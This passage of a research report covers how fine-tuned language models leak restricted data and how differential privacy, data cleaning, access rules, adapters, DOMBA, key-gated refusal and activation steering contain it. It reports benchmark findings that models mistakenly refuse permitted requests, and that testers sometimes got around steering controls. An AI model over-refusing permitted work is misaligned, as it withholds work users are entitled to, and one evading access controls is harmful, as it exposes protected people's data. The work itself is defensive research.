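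If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose someone puts the odds that a patient's record is in the data at 1 to 100. However long they study the model, what they learn from it can't justify raising those odds above about 7 to 100.

The guarantee is much weaker for groups of records. If the hospital has ten letters about the same patient, the limit for all ten together is 10 × 2 = 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. Odds of 1 to 100 could then rise to almost 5 million to 1, which is near certainty. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

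The hospital can fix this by treating everything about one patient as a single record, though it will need to add more noise to get the same ε. Bob's company can't easily do the same, because its pay policy may appear in hundreds of files. Segal and colleagues note that differential privacy suits secrets found in one or a few records, and that extending it to a whole restricted topic makes the model perform too poorly to be practical.

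The best-known language model trained this way from the start is Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. The price was a large loss of ability:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
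|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that VaultGemma is about five years behind ordinary models. It seems to have no public successor, so an owner who wants differential privacy throughout has to accept a small and rather weak model. Even VaultGemma's guarantee has the group problem, because a long report fills several sequences and Google used some documents as many as seven times, with each copy counting as a separate record.

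VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only Google's training data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, it revealed 46 percent of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Most owners of restricted data need to protect the data they use for fine-tuning, not the model's original training data. They can start from a strong public model and apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning.

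Noor and colleagues tried this with ε set to 5 and recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts across the four models. By the rule of thumb, the 2,400 attempts on each model put its leak rate below about 0.13 percent. The true limit is somewhat higher, because they tested the same 800 strings on three training runs of each model. The method protected even the secrets that appeared 50 times, for which the formal limit is 50 × 5 = 250, too high to guarantee anything.

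The noise was necessary, because when the researchers capped each record's influence without adding it, Llama still gave away every secret that appeared 50 times. But the noise also greatly reduced accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which has three possible answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 percent. Gemma 2, the largest of the four models, fell from 87 to 74 percent, and VaultGemma fell to the level of guessing.

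On the hospital summaries, Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut the number of times a model produced names from the dataset by more than 60 percent, but results varied widely between training runs. Training the finished model to prefer answers with the names masked was more consistent and worked better when testers sampled many answers to each question. But this method gives no guarantee of privacy, and it may only teach the model not to output names that it still stores.

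### Cleaning the data and filtering the answers

Owners can also remove risky material before training, which is cheaper and does less harm to the model. Noor and colleagues' results suggest that deduplication, which deletes repeated passages, should help a great deal. When they gave Gemma 2 the same 50 secrets, they recovered 90 percent if each secret appeared ten times and none if each appeared once. But deduplication will miss a diagnosis that ten doctors have each described in their own words. It may also leave templates in place. Borkar and colleagues found that the passages a model memorised usually shared many more short phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than similar passages it did not memorise.

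They also built a program that predicts which passages a model will memorise, based on how the model responds to them before fine-tuning. Removing the riskiest 10 percent cut verbatim recall of computer code from 3.7 to 1.9 percent of passages, and almost eliminated it for web pages and books. Removing a random 10 percent made little difference. The model's general abilities hardly suffered, so removing the riskiest passages looks sensible for most owners. However, this still leaves about 19,000 memorised passages in every million for code, and nobody has shown that it stops the model from paraphrasing its training data.

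Scrubbing deletes or replaces identifying details such as names and account numbers. A simple program can find account numbers because they follow patterns. Names don't, and Szep and colleagues needed pattern matching, a language model and manual checks to label the names in their summaries. Even perfect scrubbing leaves details that identify a person indirectly, such as the delivery dates in Foresight's records. Scrubbing also does little to protect company secrets, since a plan to close a factory may contain no personal details.

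An output filter that compares each answer with the training data can block exact copies, but it misses paraphrases. If it blocks only text that is in the restricted files, a user can also confirm a guessed sentence by seeing it blocked. Filters that check only the text don't prevent membership inference that relies on the model's confidence. An operator can hide or blur the confidence scores, but according to Bhatt and colleagues, this often makes the model less useful and guarantees little.

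A person can catch leaks that a filter misses, as the staff who check results leaving a trusted research environment do, but nobody can read 10,000 answers a day that carefully. Bhatt and colleagues argue that only exact access rules are enough. They object that all of these methods make a leak less likely but don't establish whether the person asking is allowed to know the answer.

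## Working out who may use the trained model

Under the strictest rule for choosing a model's users, which comes from Bhatt and colleagues, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its fine-tuning data. NIH has a similar rule for models trained on its genomic records. US classification law would probably lead to a similar rule too, although no authority seems to have publicly applied that law to model weights. Requiring access to every document protects secrets well, but it can exclude people to whom the model would have revealed nothing secret. The rule is also hard to follow when permissions change after training.

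### Why the rule protects secrets

Under the all-documents rule, even a model that recites its training files word for word reveals no secrets to its users, since they could have opened those files anyway. The owner therefore doesn't need to measure how much the model has memorised. With ∩ meaning the people who are on both lists, the rule is:

people who may use the model = list for file 1 ∩ list for file 2 ∩ … ∩ list for file *n*

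Adding a file can shorten the result but never lengthen it, and a single file that Bob can't open is enough to exclude him.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. The company must start from a public model, because users would also need permission to read any restricted files the starting model had already learned. The access control lists must be correct, and Bhatt and colleagues leave detecting errors in them to other work. Finally, the rule must cover everyone who receives the model's answers. If Alice uses a model to draft an email to Bob, Bob also needs permission to read the training files. If he works for another company, Bhatt and colleagues would have the system switch to a public model.

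### Choosing the files and the users together

A company that trains on everything it has may end up with a model that nobody can use. Take a company with four groups of staff and 210 files:

| Files | Groups that may read them |
|---|---|
| 100 handbook files | Legal, human resources (HR), Engineering, Sales |
| 40 files | Legal, HR |
| 60 files | Engineering, Sales |
| 10 files | HR |

No group can read both the 40 files and the 60 files, so a model trained on all 210 would have no permitted users. The company has to leave some files out, and its choice of files determines who can use the model.

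Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a problem about a graph, which is a set of dots joined by lines. Each file and each group is a dot, and a line joins each file to every group that may read it. The graph is bipartite, meaning that its dots fall into two sets, here files and groups, and no line joins two dots in the same set. A biclique is a selection of files and groups in which every selected file has a line to every selected group. Any biclique is a safe choice, since all of its groups can read all of its files.

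To compare bicliques, Bhatt and colleagues count the lines in each one, which is the number of files times the number of groups:

| Groups that may use the model | Files it can learn from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 100 | 400 |
| Engineering and Sales | 160 | 320 |
| Legal and HR | 140 | 280 |
| HR | 150 | 150 |

Engineering and Sales get 160 files because they can read the handbook as well as their own 60.

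The handbook scores highest, though it is the least specialised material the company has. Everyone can already read it, and a general-purpose model that looks things up in it might do nearly as well as one trained on it. The score measures how widely the company can share its files, not how useful the model will be.

The simplest way for an administrator to correct for this is to name the intended users first. The software then goes through the files once and keeps those that all of the named groups may read. Another way is to set a minimum number of files. A minimum of 120 would rule out the handbook model and leave Engineering and Sales with the highest score. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest giving important files or users more weight in future versions. If each specialised file counted double, Engineering and Sales would score 440, compared with the handbook model's 400.

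Counting people instead of groups can even change which option scores higher. If Engineering and Sales had 400 staff each and Legal and HR had 25 each, the handbook would score 85,000 (100 files times 850 people) and the Engineering and Sales model would score 128,000 (160 files times 800 people).

Once someone has chosen the groups, finding their files is easy. The hard part is that there are so many possible sets of groups. Four groups give 15 combinations, but 50 groups give more than a quadrillion. Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

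1. List every distinct access control list in the company. The example has four.
2. For each list, collect all the files that everyone on it may read.
3. Add any other group that may read all of those files.
4. Discard combinations with too few files or too few groups.
5. Choose the one with the highest score.

The shortcut always finds the largest biclique if the best set of groups matches the list on some file. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies often have a few lists that cover a great many files. Without such a match, the shortcut can miss the largest biclique. For example, if Legal, HR and Finance share 50 files, and Legal, HR and Sales share another 50, a model for Legal and HR alone could use all 100 files and would score 200. But no file lists only Legal and HR, so the shortcut tries only the two longer lists, which score 150 each.

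Microsoft put an early version of this method into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large companies fine-tune models on their own files. The company chooses the files and the groups of staff who will use the model. The software leaves out any file that those groups can't read, and suggests other groups that would let the model learn from as many files as possible. Microsoft still advises customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data". Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many files or users the method leaves out in real companies.

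### NIH's rule for genomic models

In March 2025, NIH issued a notice limiting access to models trained on its genomic records to approved researchers. Researchers who received these records had already agreed not to share them, or anything derived from them, with people outside their approved application. The notice extended this agreement to generative models, regardless of how much of the data they have memorised.

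The ban on keeping a model after the project closes adds a time limit that Bhatt and colleagues' rule lacks, but researchers can apply to renew the project and continue using the model.

NIH meant these restrictions to be temporary. Two months later, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described them as a pause. It asked how serious the risk of leakage was and which technologies could reduce it. It also promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share their models.

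That guidance does not seem to have been published. In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a broader draft policy on which human data needs controlled access, but its requirements don't mention AI models or weights. The closest parallel is a proposal about imputation servers, which fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel built from other people's genomes. Users upload genetic data and get results back without receiving the panel. NIH currently doesn't let researchers build these servers from its restricted records. Under the draft they could, if they protected the panel from disclosure and known attacks, they met NIH's security standards, and a federal agency funded or ran the server.

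If NIH treated AI models the same way, outsiders could query a hosted model while the weights stayed in a secure environment. NIH would then be abandoning the all-documents rule, since these users would not have permission to read the training data. It would have to rely on evidence that the model leaks very little of that data.

The draft drew 142 responses, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Some researchers objected that the draft's security requirements were too burdensome for data that no longer identifies anyone. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support AI development inside controlled-access environments.

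In November 2026, Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration. The 2025 restrictions appear to remain in force. *Data Sharing in Digital Age*, a National Cancer Institute presentation (Boja, 2026), describes them as current policy. The pause is now in its 21st month.

### What classification law implies for weights

Under Obama's executive order on classified information, a document that restates classified information takes on the markings of its sources. If weights count as restating the training data in a new form, one Top Secret report among 500 Confidential ones makes the whole model Top Secret. Users of a model trained on reports from three compartments would need access to all three. This is close to the all-documents rule, except that access depends on labels instead of individual files. It is looser in one respect, because two people with the same clearance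 and compartments may need to know different things.

The model's answers are harder to mark, because nobody can tell which of the 501 reports an answer came from. The cautious choice is to mark every answer Top Secret, even one that only corrects the grammar of a routine email, but this would worsen the military's over-classification problem.

The rule on compilations is also hard to apply to a model. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a staff training document, warns that unclassified information may become classified when someone combines it. An official can read a compiled report to see what it reveals, but what a model reveals depends on the questions people ask, so the official can't examine all of it in advance.

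The all-documents rule is also inadequate for compilations. It works only if a person who may read each file may also know whatever follows from all of them together. This is usually a fair assumption in a company. But a naval clerk might be allowed to see each of a thousand supply orders without being allowed to know the submarine movements they jointly reveal. Even the strictest rule based on access to documents would let too many people use a model trained on those orders.

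Whether weights count as a derived document or a compilation therefore matters, but there seems to be no official public answer. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) sets classification standards for the whole US government. Its March guidance on AI (ISOO, 2026) forbids staff to enter classified information into systems connected to the internet or into environments not accredited for such material. It distinguishes between systems that learn from user input and systems that stay fixed, which helps an agency judge whether a question might leak. But it does not explain how to mark a model that has already learned classified material.

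In early December 2026, no other notice on ISOO's list had AI in its title. ISOO's notice clarifying the rule on compilations dates from 2017, before the current kind of language model existed.

Agencies may have secret internal rules. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon is preparing secure environments for training on classified data, so the Pentagon presumably intends to treat the resulting weights as classified. That would determine which computers the model runs on, but the Pentagon would still have to decide which cleared staff may use it.

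### Models that reveal almost nothing

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a million old patient letters to send each new letter to one of ten departments. The model outputs only the department's name. Under the all-documents rule, a clerk could use the model only with permission to read all million letters, which probably nobody has. Yet each answer can carry at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information, and nearly all of that concerns the new letter.

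The all-documents rule is stricter than its purpose requires. Bhatt and colleagues' underlying requirement is that using a model should not give anyone information they aren't authorised to have. Following the rule meets this requirement, but a model that leaks nothing also meets it, no matter who uses the model.

They reply that an owner can't be certain a model leaks nothing, since cleaning, filtering and differential privacy all leave some risk. The argument is strong in Bob's case, because the pay policy may appear in many files and Bob can keep asking the model questions for years.

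The argument is much weaker for the sorting model. The facts about each patient appear in only a few letters, which the hospital can protect together as one record, and the clerk can't ask the model about an old patient. A determined attacker who submitted thousands of invented letters might still learn something, such as whether a particular letter was in the training data. The hospital can test whether such an attack works and limit how many letters each clerk submits.

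Data owners already accept this kind of reasoning for statistics. In its December 2025 draft, NIH says it may advise that genomic summary results, such as how common a variant is in a large group, typically need no access controls. Those results come from the same restricted genomes as the models that researchers are not allowed to share. NIH has some reason to treat the two differently, since a table of frequencies is easier to check than a set of weights. Its notice also names only generative models, which can reproduce long stretches of their training data. A model that returns a single label may fall outside the notice, although the general ban on sharing derived data might still cover it.

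Under this rule, a few files with short access lists can exclude a lot of people, so leaving those files out of the training data often lets many more people use the model. In the company example, only HR could use a model trained on everything that HR can read. Leaving out the ten files that only HR can read would let Legal use it too. Leaving files out is a poor solution when the files with short lists are the reason for training the model.

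For a model that writes free text, the all-documents rule is a sensible default because secrets can leak in too many ways. An exception is reasonable when the model's output is narrow, each secret is confined to a few records, and skilled testers have tried to extract the data and failed. The owner then accepts a small risk of a leak so that many more people can use the model.

### When permissions change after training

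Access lists change often as people move jobs and officials reclassify reports. A file system applies the new list the next time somebody tries to open a file, but a model keeps what it learned under the old list. If Sales loses access to one of the 60 files it shares with Engineering, the all-documents rule bars Sales from the whole model. The company can either remove Sales from the list of users or retrain the model on the other 159 files so that both groups can keep using it.

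Bhatt and colleagues leave access lists that change to future work, and Copilot Tuning handles them only in part. The software copies the chosen files into a snapshot and records who could read them at that time. Microsoft explains in its guide for administrators that the snapshot doesn't reflect later changes to the files. The company's retention rules for the originals don't apply to the snapshot either. The product keeps the snapshot for as long as the model is in use, up to two years, so a copy may remain after the company has deleted the original as required.

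The owner of a tuned model can also change who may use it at any time. When Microsoft launched the product, it said that the software automatically checks whether the people who can use a model match those who can access its data. The administrators' guide doesn't explain whether this check runs again when the owner adds users. If the check doesn't run again, the owner could open the model to colleagues who were never allowed to read the files.

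Administrators can block a model immediately, which is the quickest remedy when something goes wrong. They can then retrain it, which Microsoft says generally takes between a few hours and several days. That is manageable for most companies if they don't have to do it often.

Retraining depends on the vendor, however. Microsoft announced, in a notice republished in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that tuning would stop by 20 August 2026 while the feature moved to another product. It planned a public preview from September and a general release from December. Existing models would keep working during the move. A company that needed to remove a file during the pause could block its model or reduce the list of users, but could not retrain the model through the usual route.

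Letting fewer people use a model doesn't help if its owner loses permission to use the data at all. Microsoft tells customers that they will have to retrain a model if someone whose data was used to train it makes a valid deletion request under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or a similar privacy law.

Handling deletion requests would be much harder for a model like Foresight. If one in 10,000 of its 57 million patients asked for deletion each year, NHS England would receive about 16 requests a day. It could hardly retrain the model for each one. It might collect the requests and retrain every three months, but then the model would almost always contain some withdrawn records.

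Deleting the model is the surest way to remove the data, provided the operator finds every copy, including backups and any that collaborators hold. But deletion also discards what the model learned from everyone else's data, and it doesn't remove answers that people have already saved or sent.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data by adjusting the finished weights, which is cheaper than retraining. One approach runs the training in reverse on the withdrawn file, so that the file's text becomes less likely, while continuing to train normally on other files to preserve the model's general abilities. The usual standard of success is:

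unlearned model ≈ model retrained without the withdrawn data

It is difficult to confirm that a model meets this standard. The most direct check is to retrain the model without the data and compare the two, but an operator who has done this no longer needs the unlearned model. Without a retrained model for comparison, testers have to question the unlearned one, which may have learned only to avoid a file's wording while still storing its content.

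A data owner can prepare for withdrawals by planting random codes in the files before training. If a code's exposure falls from 20 bits to about 1 after unlearning, the unlearning method has probably worked for that code, though the model might still contain paraphrases of the rest of the file. The owner can also test the method first on a small model, where retraining for comparison takes little compute.

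Neither NIH nor Microsoft offers unlearning as a substitute for deleting or retraining a model. Unlearning is hard to verify, so an owner should expect at most some protection from it until the next retraining. If a leak before then would be serious, blocking the model is safer.

Even perfectly removing one file from a model's training data doesn't remove a secret that other files repeat. Suppose Bob's company withdraws a memo about its pay policy and retrains the model without it, but 200 other training files describe the same policy. Retraining resolves the complaint if the problem was that nobody had permission to train on the memo. But to keep the policy from Bob, the company would also have to find and remove the other 200 files, or stop him from using the model.

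## Serving people with different permissions from one system

Suppose an agency has ten compartments, and its analysts differ in which ones they may see. Under the all-documents rule, every combination of compartments needs its own model. Ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and each additional compartment roughly doubles the number. The agency could train only the models its analysts need today, but it would have to train another whenever someone's access changed to a combination that no existing model covered.

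Training one adapter for each compartment takes much less compute than training separate models. The system attaches only the adapters an analyst is entitled to use, so her model contains nothing from the other compartments. Another design combines two models trained on different compartments, so that a secret only one of them has learned is unlikely to appear in an answer. A third uses a single model trained on all the compartments, which the operator trains or steers to withhold whatever each user isn't allowed to see. This design is the hardest to trust because the secrets are still in the model's weights.

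### One adapter for each compartment

A LoRA adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the correction is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

adapted weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. Ten such adapters would add about 4 percent to the size of the model.

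The agency trains each adapter on one compartment, starting from the same public model every time. When an analyst signs in, ordinary security software looks up her permissions and assembles her model:

analyst's model = public model + adapters for the compartments she may see

*SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of system "provably secure". No part of the analyst's model was trained on the other compartments, so no wording of a question can extract their contents. Like the all-documents rule, the proof assumes that the agency has sorted its files correctly and that the public model contains no secrets. If the analyst may see compartments A, B and C but is writing to a colleague who may see only A and B, she can also detach C's adapter so that none of C's secrets end up in the message.

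Adapters would let the company in the previous section train on all 210 of its files. It would need one adapter for each distinct access list, or four in total. HR staff would use three of them: one for the handbook, one for the files they share with Legal and one for their own ten files. An agency whose reports often draw on two or three compartments would need extra adapters for those combinations, and could end up with far more than ten.

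Two other 2025 systems take the same general approach. Permissioned LLMs, by Jayaraman and colleagues, groups records that require the same credentials and fine-tunes a small set of weights, called an adapter, for each group. AC-LoRA, by Lazier and colleagues, also uses a separate adapter for each domain. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* objects that Permissioned LLMs captures broad divisions, such as finance and health care, but not differences in access among people within each division.

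### Combining adapters

Adapters work worst when an analyst needs several compartments to answer one question. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) treated 21 websites as compartments and trained an adapter for each, using four models with about 7 billion weights. For each question, their software picks the best-matching adapter from those the user is allowed to use.

The system was tested by giving a model the first half of a web page from the training data and measuring how well it predicted the second half. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a score of 1 is perfect.

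| Model | No access to the right adapter | Access to all adapters, using the best match | Access to all adapters, averaging the best two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 16.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 68.0 | 3.1 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 28.2 | 1.9 | 34.8 |

All four models did much worse without access to the right adapter, as intended. But averaging two adapters reduced performance about as much, or more, even though the right adapter was one of the two over 80 percent of the time. A user with access to all 21 websites would therefore do best with one adapter at a time, but the software picked the right one for only 69 to 81 percent of pages. The test is also weak evidence of how useful the models would be for new work, because it measures how well they memorized pages that were repeated ten times in training.

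Alabdulkareem and colleagues looked for better ways to combine adapters. They trained Llama 2 adapters on three databases, one adapter for each, to turn questions in English into database queries. They then asked questions that needed two or three of the databases, such as which managers of Texas stores had also taught English. They scored each query by the number of edits it would take to correct it, relative to its length. These are the averages over questions about one, two and three databases:

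| Method | Edits relative to query length |
|---|---|
| Add the adapters' weights together | 1.88 |
| Add the adapters' outputs at each layer | 0.78 |
| Keep the strongest output at each layer | 0.55 |
| Run each adapter separately and keep the highest score for each possible next word | 0.21 |
| One model trained on all three databases, with no access control | 0.35 |

The best method did even better than the single model, but only after the databases were reorganised. Without that step, it scored 0.42. The method suits database queries because usually only one adapter has learned the relevant table names, so that adapter's scores stand out. They would stand out less in an intelligence assessment where each sentence depends on several compartments. The method is also slow, because it runs the whole model once for every adapter.

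A query that is nearly right can still return the wrong answer, and Alabdulkareem and colleagues don't say how many of the combined adapters' queries worked. The single model wrote correct queries for at least 98 percent of questions about one database but for less than 2 percent of those that spanned several, so much of the difficulty comes from spanning databases. When the researchers also trained a model on examples that spanned the databases, it got at least 98 percent of those questions right. An agency can't easily do the same, because each such example would belong to several compartments and need an extra adapter.

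Retrieval handles these questions more easily, since passages from several compartments can go into the same prompt. Alabdulkareem and colleagues object that a model can't search accurately in a field it doesn't understand. An agency could use adapters to teach the model the language of each compartment and retrieval to supply facts from the analyst's own library.

### Withdrawing one owner's data

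Adapters make it easier to remove data after training. If the agency loses permission to use a file, it has to retrain only the adapter that was trained on that file.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea to larger parts of a model, called experts. Some layers contain several experts, each an alternative set of weights, and a small program called a router sends each word to a few of them. Each data owner can train an expert on its own data and contribute the expert instead of the data. If an owner later withdraws, the others can remove its expert and keep using the rest of the model.

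Removable experts would suit a consortium like MELLODDY, in which ten drug companies trained shared layers together. A company that left could not take back what those layers had learned from its data, but it could withdraw an expert trained on that data. Removable experts would help much less if one patient asked to leave a health service's model, because removing an expert removes everything it learned from everyone's data.

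### Combining two models to hide secrets

Each adapter learns from only one compartment, which may not contain enough data. For example, one department's emails may be too few to teach a model how the organisation writes. Segal and colleagues designed DOMBA to let a model learn such general patterns from every compartment without revealing any one compartment's secrets.

DOMBA divides the compartments into two halves and trains a model on each half. Both models should learn patterns common across the organisation, such as how its letters usually end, but only one will learn a fact found in a single compartment, such as which factory is about to close. When a user asks a question, each model gives a probability to every possible next word, and DOMBA favours the words that are reasonably likely under both models.

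For each word *t*, DOMBA divides the probability *p*(*t*) that a model gives it by the model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean over all the words in its vocabulary:

*r*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / typical probability

It then takes the smaller of the two models' values, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

score(*t*) = min(*r*₁(*t*), *r*₂(*t*))

Suppose a sentence about the factory must end with one of 1,000 towns. The first model has learned the secret, so it gives the right town a probability of 90 percent and divides the rest equally among the others. The second model gives every town 0.1 percent. A simple average would give the right town about 45 percent, but DOMBA gives it about 0.1 percent, which is no better than chance.

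Segal and colleagues prove a limit on what the combination can reveal. If *r*(*t*) is the combined model's value for a word, then for every word:

*r*(*t*) / *r*₁(*t*) ≤ √D and *r*(*t*) / *r*₂(*t*) ≤ √D

Here D is the typical factor by which the two models' values differ, again as a geometric mean over all words. If D is 4, the combined model can raise a word's value to at most twice its value in the model that was not trained on the secret. No other way of combining the two models guarantees a lower limit. But the limit applies to each word separately, so over a ten-word secret, a factor of two per word could multiply to about a thousand.

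So far, this hides every compartment from everyone. To give a department's staff access to its files, DOMBA copies the model that has not seen those files and trains the copy on them. The copy and the other model have then both learned the department's secrets, so taking the smaller value no longer hides them.

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on a language model from 2018 with only 117 million weights. They used two datasets, one of reviews of 50 films and one of ten kinds of recipe, and treated each film or kind of recipe as a compartment. They also planted random phrases in the data and measured their exposure. An exposure of about 1 bit means that the model has not memorised the phrase.

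| Measure | One model trained on everything | A separate model for each compartment | DOMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on permitted recipes | 15.6 | 27.9 | 16.9 |
| Perplexity on permitted film reviews | 41.6 | 54.2 | 42.5 |
| Exposure of restricted phrases, recipes (bits) | 14.5 | none | 2.9 |
| Exposure of restricted phrases, film reviews (bits) | 28.0 | none | 2.4 |

DOMBA was nearly as useful as the model trained on everything and leaked far less. The separate models were trained with LoRA, so their results also suggest how much usefulness an agency would lose by giving each compartment its own adapter. The loss would probably be smaller with a modern public model, which can already write well without training on the agency's files.

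DOMBA hides only secrets that stay within one half of the data. If the pay policy at Bob's company appears in HR's files in one half and Sales' files in the other, both models will learn it and DOMBA will reveal it. So compartments that share secrets have to go in the same half, which is impossible if all the compartments overlap. DOMBA also has to run two models for every answer. Segal and colleagues did not test it for people with access to several compartments.

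### Training one model to withhold

In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer protected questions only when the prompt includes a secret key, a string of ten random tokens. They used pairs of answers, one detailed and one a refusal, and rewarded the detailed answer if the prompt contained the key and the refusal if it didn't. An operator's software could add the key automatically after checking who the user is.

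They tested this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. In one trial the key protected all medical questions, and in another it protected facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. The models remained useful. With the key, Llama 3 scored 92.5 on medical questions, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its scores on general tests were also close to the ordinary version's.

The models decided correctly whether to answer in 95 to 100 percent of cases, but in most of these they were supposed to answer. The detailed scores imply that without the key, the models answered less than 1 percent of the protected medical questions but between 1 and 17 percent of those about 20 particular authors. A model can probably learn to refuse a whole subject more easily than questions about particular people. However, when Liu and colleagues tried wrong keys, the models refused every protected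 question, which is hard to reconcile with the higher rates.

SudoLM has only one key and two levels of access, so it could not serve an agency with ten compartments. The key is also fixed in training, which makes it hard to replace. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) allows more levels by using keys to select adapters, each of which applies a different policy, such as revealing everything or masking personal details.

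### Steering a model while it runs

When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. An operator can steer the model by changing the activations, without changing any weights. Two related projects found that a model's activations for the same question form separate clusters when the prompt gives the user different permissions. They use these clusters to steer the model towards answers that the user is allowed to see.

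*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes AAAC, a method that needs no training. AAAC averages the activations from sample questions for each department, then compares each new question's activations with the average for the user's department. If the two are close, the model answers normally. If they are far apart, it refuses. If the distance is in between, AAAC moves the activations towards the user's department and away from the others.

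Permit, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, learns a correction for each permission level:

new activations = old activations + α × correction for the user's permission level

The number α sets the strength. If it is too low, the model leaks restricted information, and if it is too high, the model loses information the user is allowed to have. Sun and colleagues got the best results at about 0.5.

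The tests of Permit used questions about documents from a medical management system, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each role. The usefulness score, from 0 to 1, measures how completely and accurately the answers gave the permitted facts.

| Method | Llama 3.1: answers that leaked | Llama 3.1: usefulness | Qwen 2.5: answers that leaked | Qwen 2.5: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
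| No control | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

The results are good, but the restricted documents were in the prompt, not the training data. The permission levels specified which fields of a record each person could see, so a simple program could have deleted the other fields before the model read them. Permit would be more valuable for facts the model learned in training, which such a program can't delete, but the experiment did not test this.

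The evidence for AAAC has a similar weakness, because the models used to test it had never learned any of the company's secrets and so had little to reveal. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 11,000 invented questions for five company departments, using three public models with 7 to 8 billion weights. AAAC cut the rate at which restricted terms appeared from between 2.5 and 4.7 percent to below 1 percent. When testers tried to get around the restrictions, they succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent without any control. AAAC kept the answers useful but made them 10 to 25 percent slower.

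Least-privilege models go further by temporarily removing part of the model's computation. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, rewrite a table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, of which the operator uses only the first *g*:

weights in use = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + piece *g*

A lower *g* makes the model less capable, and the operator can restore the missing pieces for the next user. In one experiment, a model with 1 billion weights failed on difficult puzzles when *g* was reduced but could still solve easy ones. In another, researchers lowered the scores of a model with 0.5 billion weights in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects.

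Rauba and colleagues didn't test whether the method can hide particular documents, and they warn that the suppressed abilities may be recoverable. Secrets may not fit into a few pieces. The method seems better suited to restricting a subject than to separating one department's files from another's.

### How well models follow access rules

An operator could also tell the model who the user is and what that person may see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* measures how well this works for database queries. Klisura and colleagues gave each database four roles, the broadest with full access and the narrowest limited to a few harmless tables, and asked models to write a query or refuse. In a second version of the test, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the user's permissions. The table shows the percentage of forbidden requests that the system refused.

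| Model | Simpler databases, one step | Simpler databases, with a check | Harder databases, one step | Harder databases, with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 86 | 76 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion weights) | 92 | 87 | 94 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58 | 88 | 83 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 84 | 61 | 87 |

The check helped in most cases, but the systems still allowed at least 5 percent of forbidden requests. They also refused too often, and on the harder databases about 23 percent of refusals were mistaken even with the check. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

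Fine-tuning on access rules helped with familiar kinds of database but carried over poorly to others. A fine-tuned Mistral model refused 93 percent of forbidden requests on the simpler databases, and 94 percent of its refusals were correct. On the harder databases, which it had not trained on, it refused 81 percent, and only 56 percent of its refusals were correct. All the methods did worse when the access rules were longer, which is a problem for large organisations with complicated permissions.

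It may be better to have separate software decide whether a request is permitted. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* found that models that decided whether to refuse while writing an answer were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than models that only classified requests as permitted or forbidden. The extra errors were mostly unnecessary refusals. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) instead trains the model to work through the user's permissions as part of its reasoning.

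An ordinary program can do better than any of these models on database queries. Klisura and colleagues used one to find the correct decisions by checking which tables and columns each query needed. Such a program can't check a paragraph of English, because the paragraph doesn't list its sources.

### Why an owner might still use one model

With adapters, the model serving an unauthorised user never contains the restricted data. An auditor can confirm this from a record of which adapters the system attached, much as they would check who opened a file. If a model is instead trained to withhold data it contains, the owner has to rely on that training to prevent leaks. Testing can show that leaks are rare, but Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for Permit and recommend adding it to existing access controls rather than replacing them.

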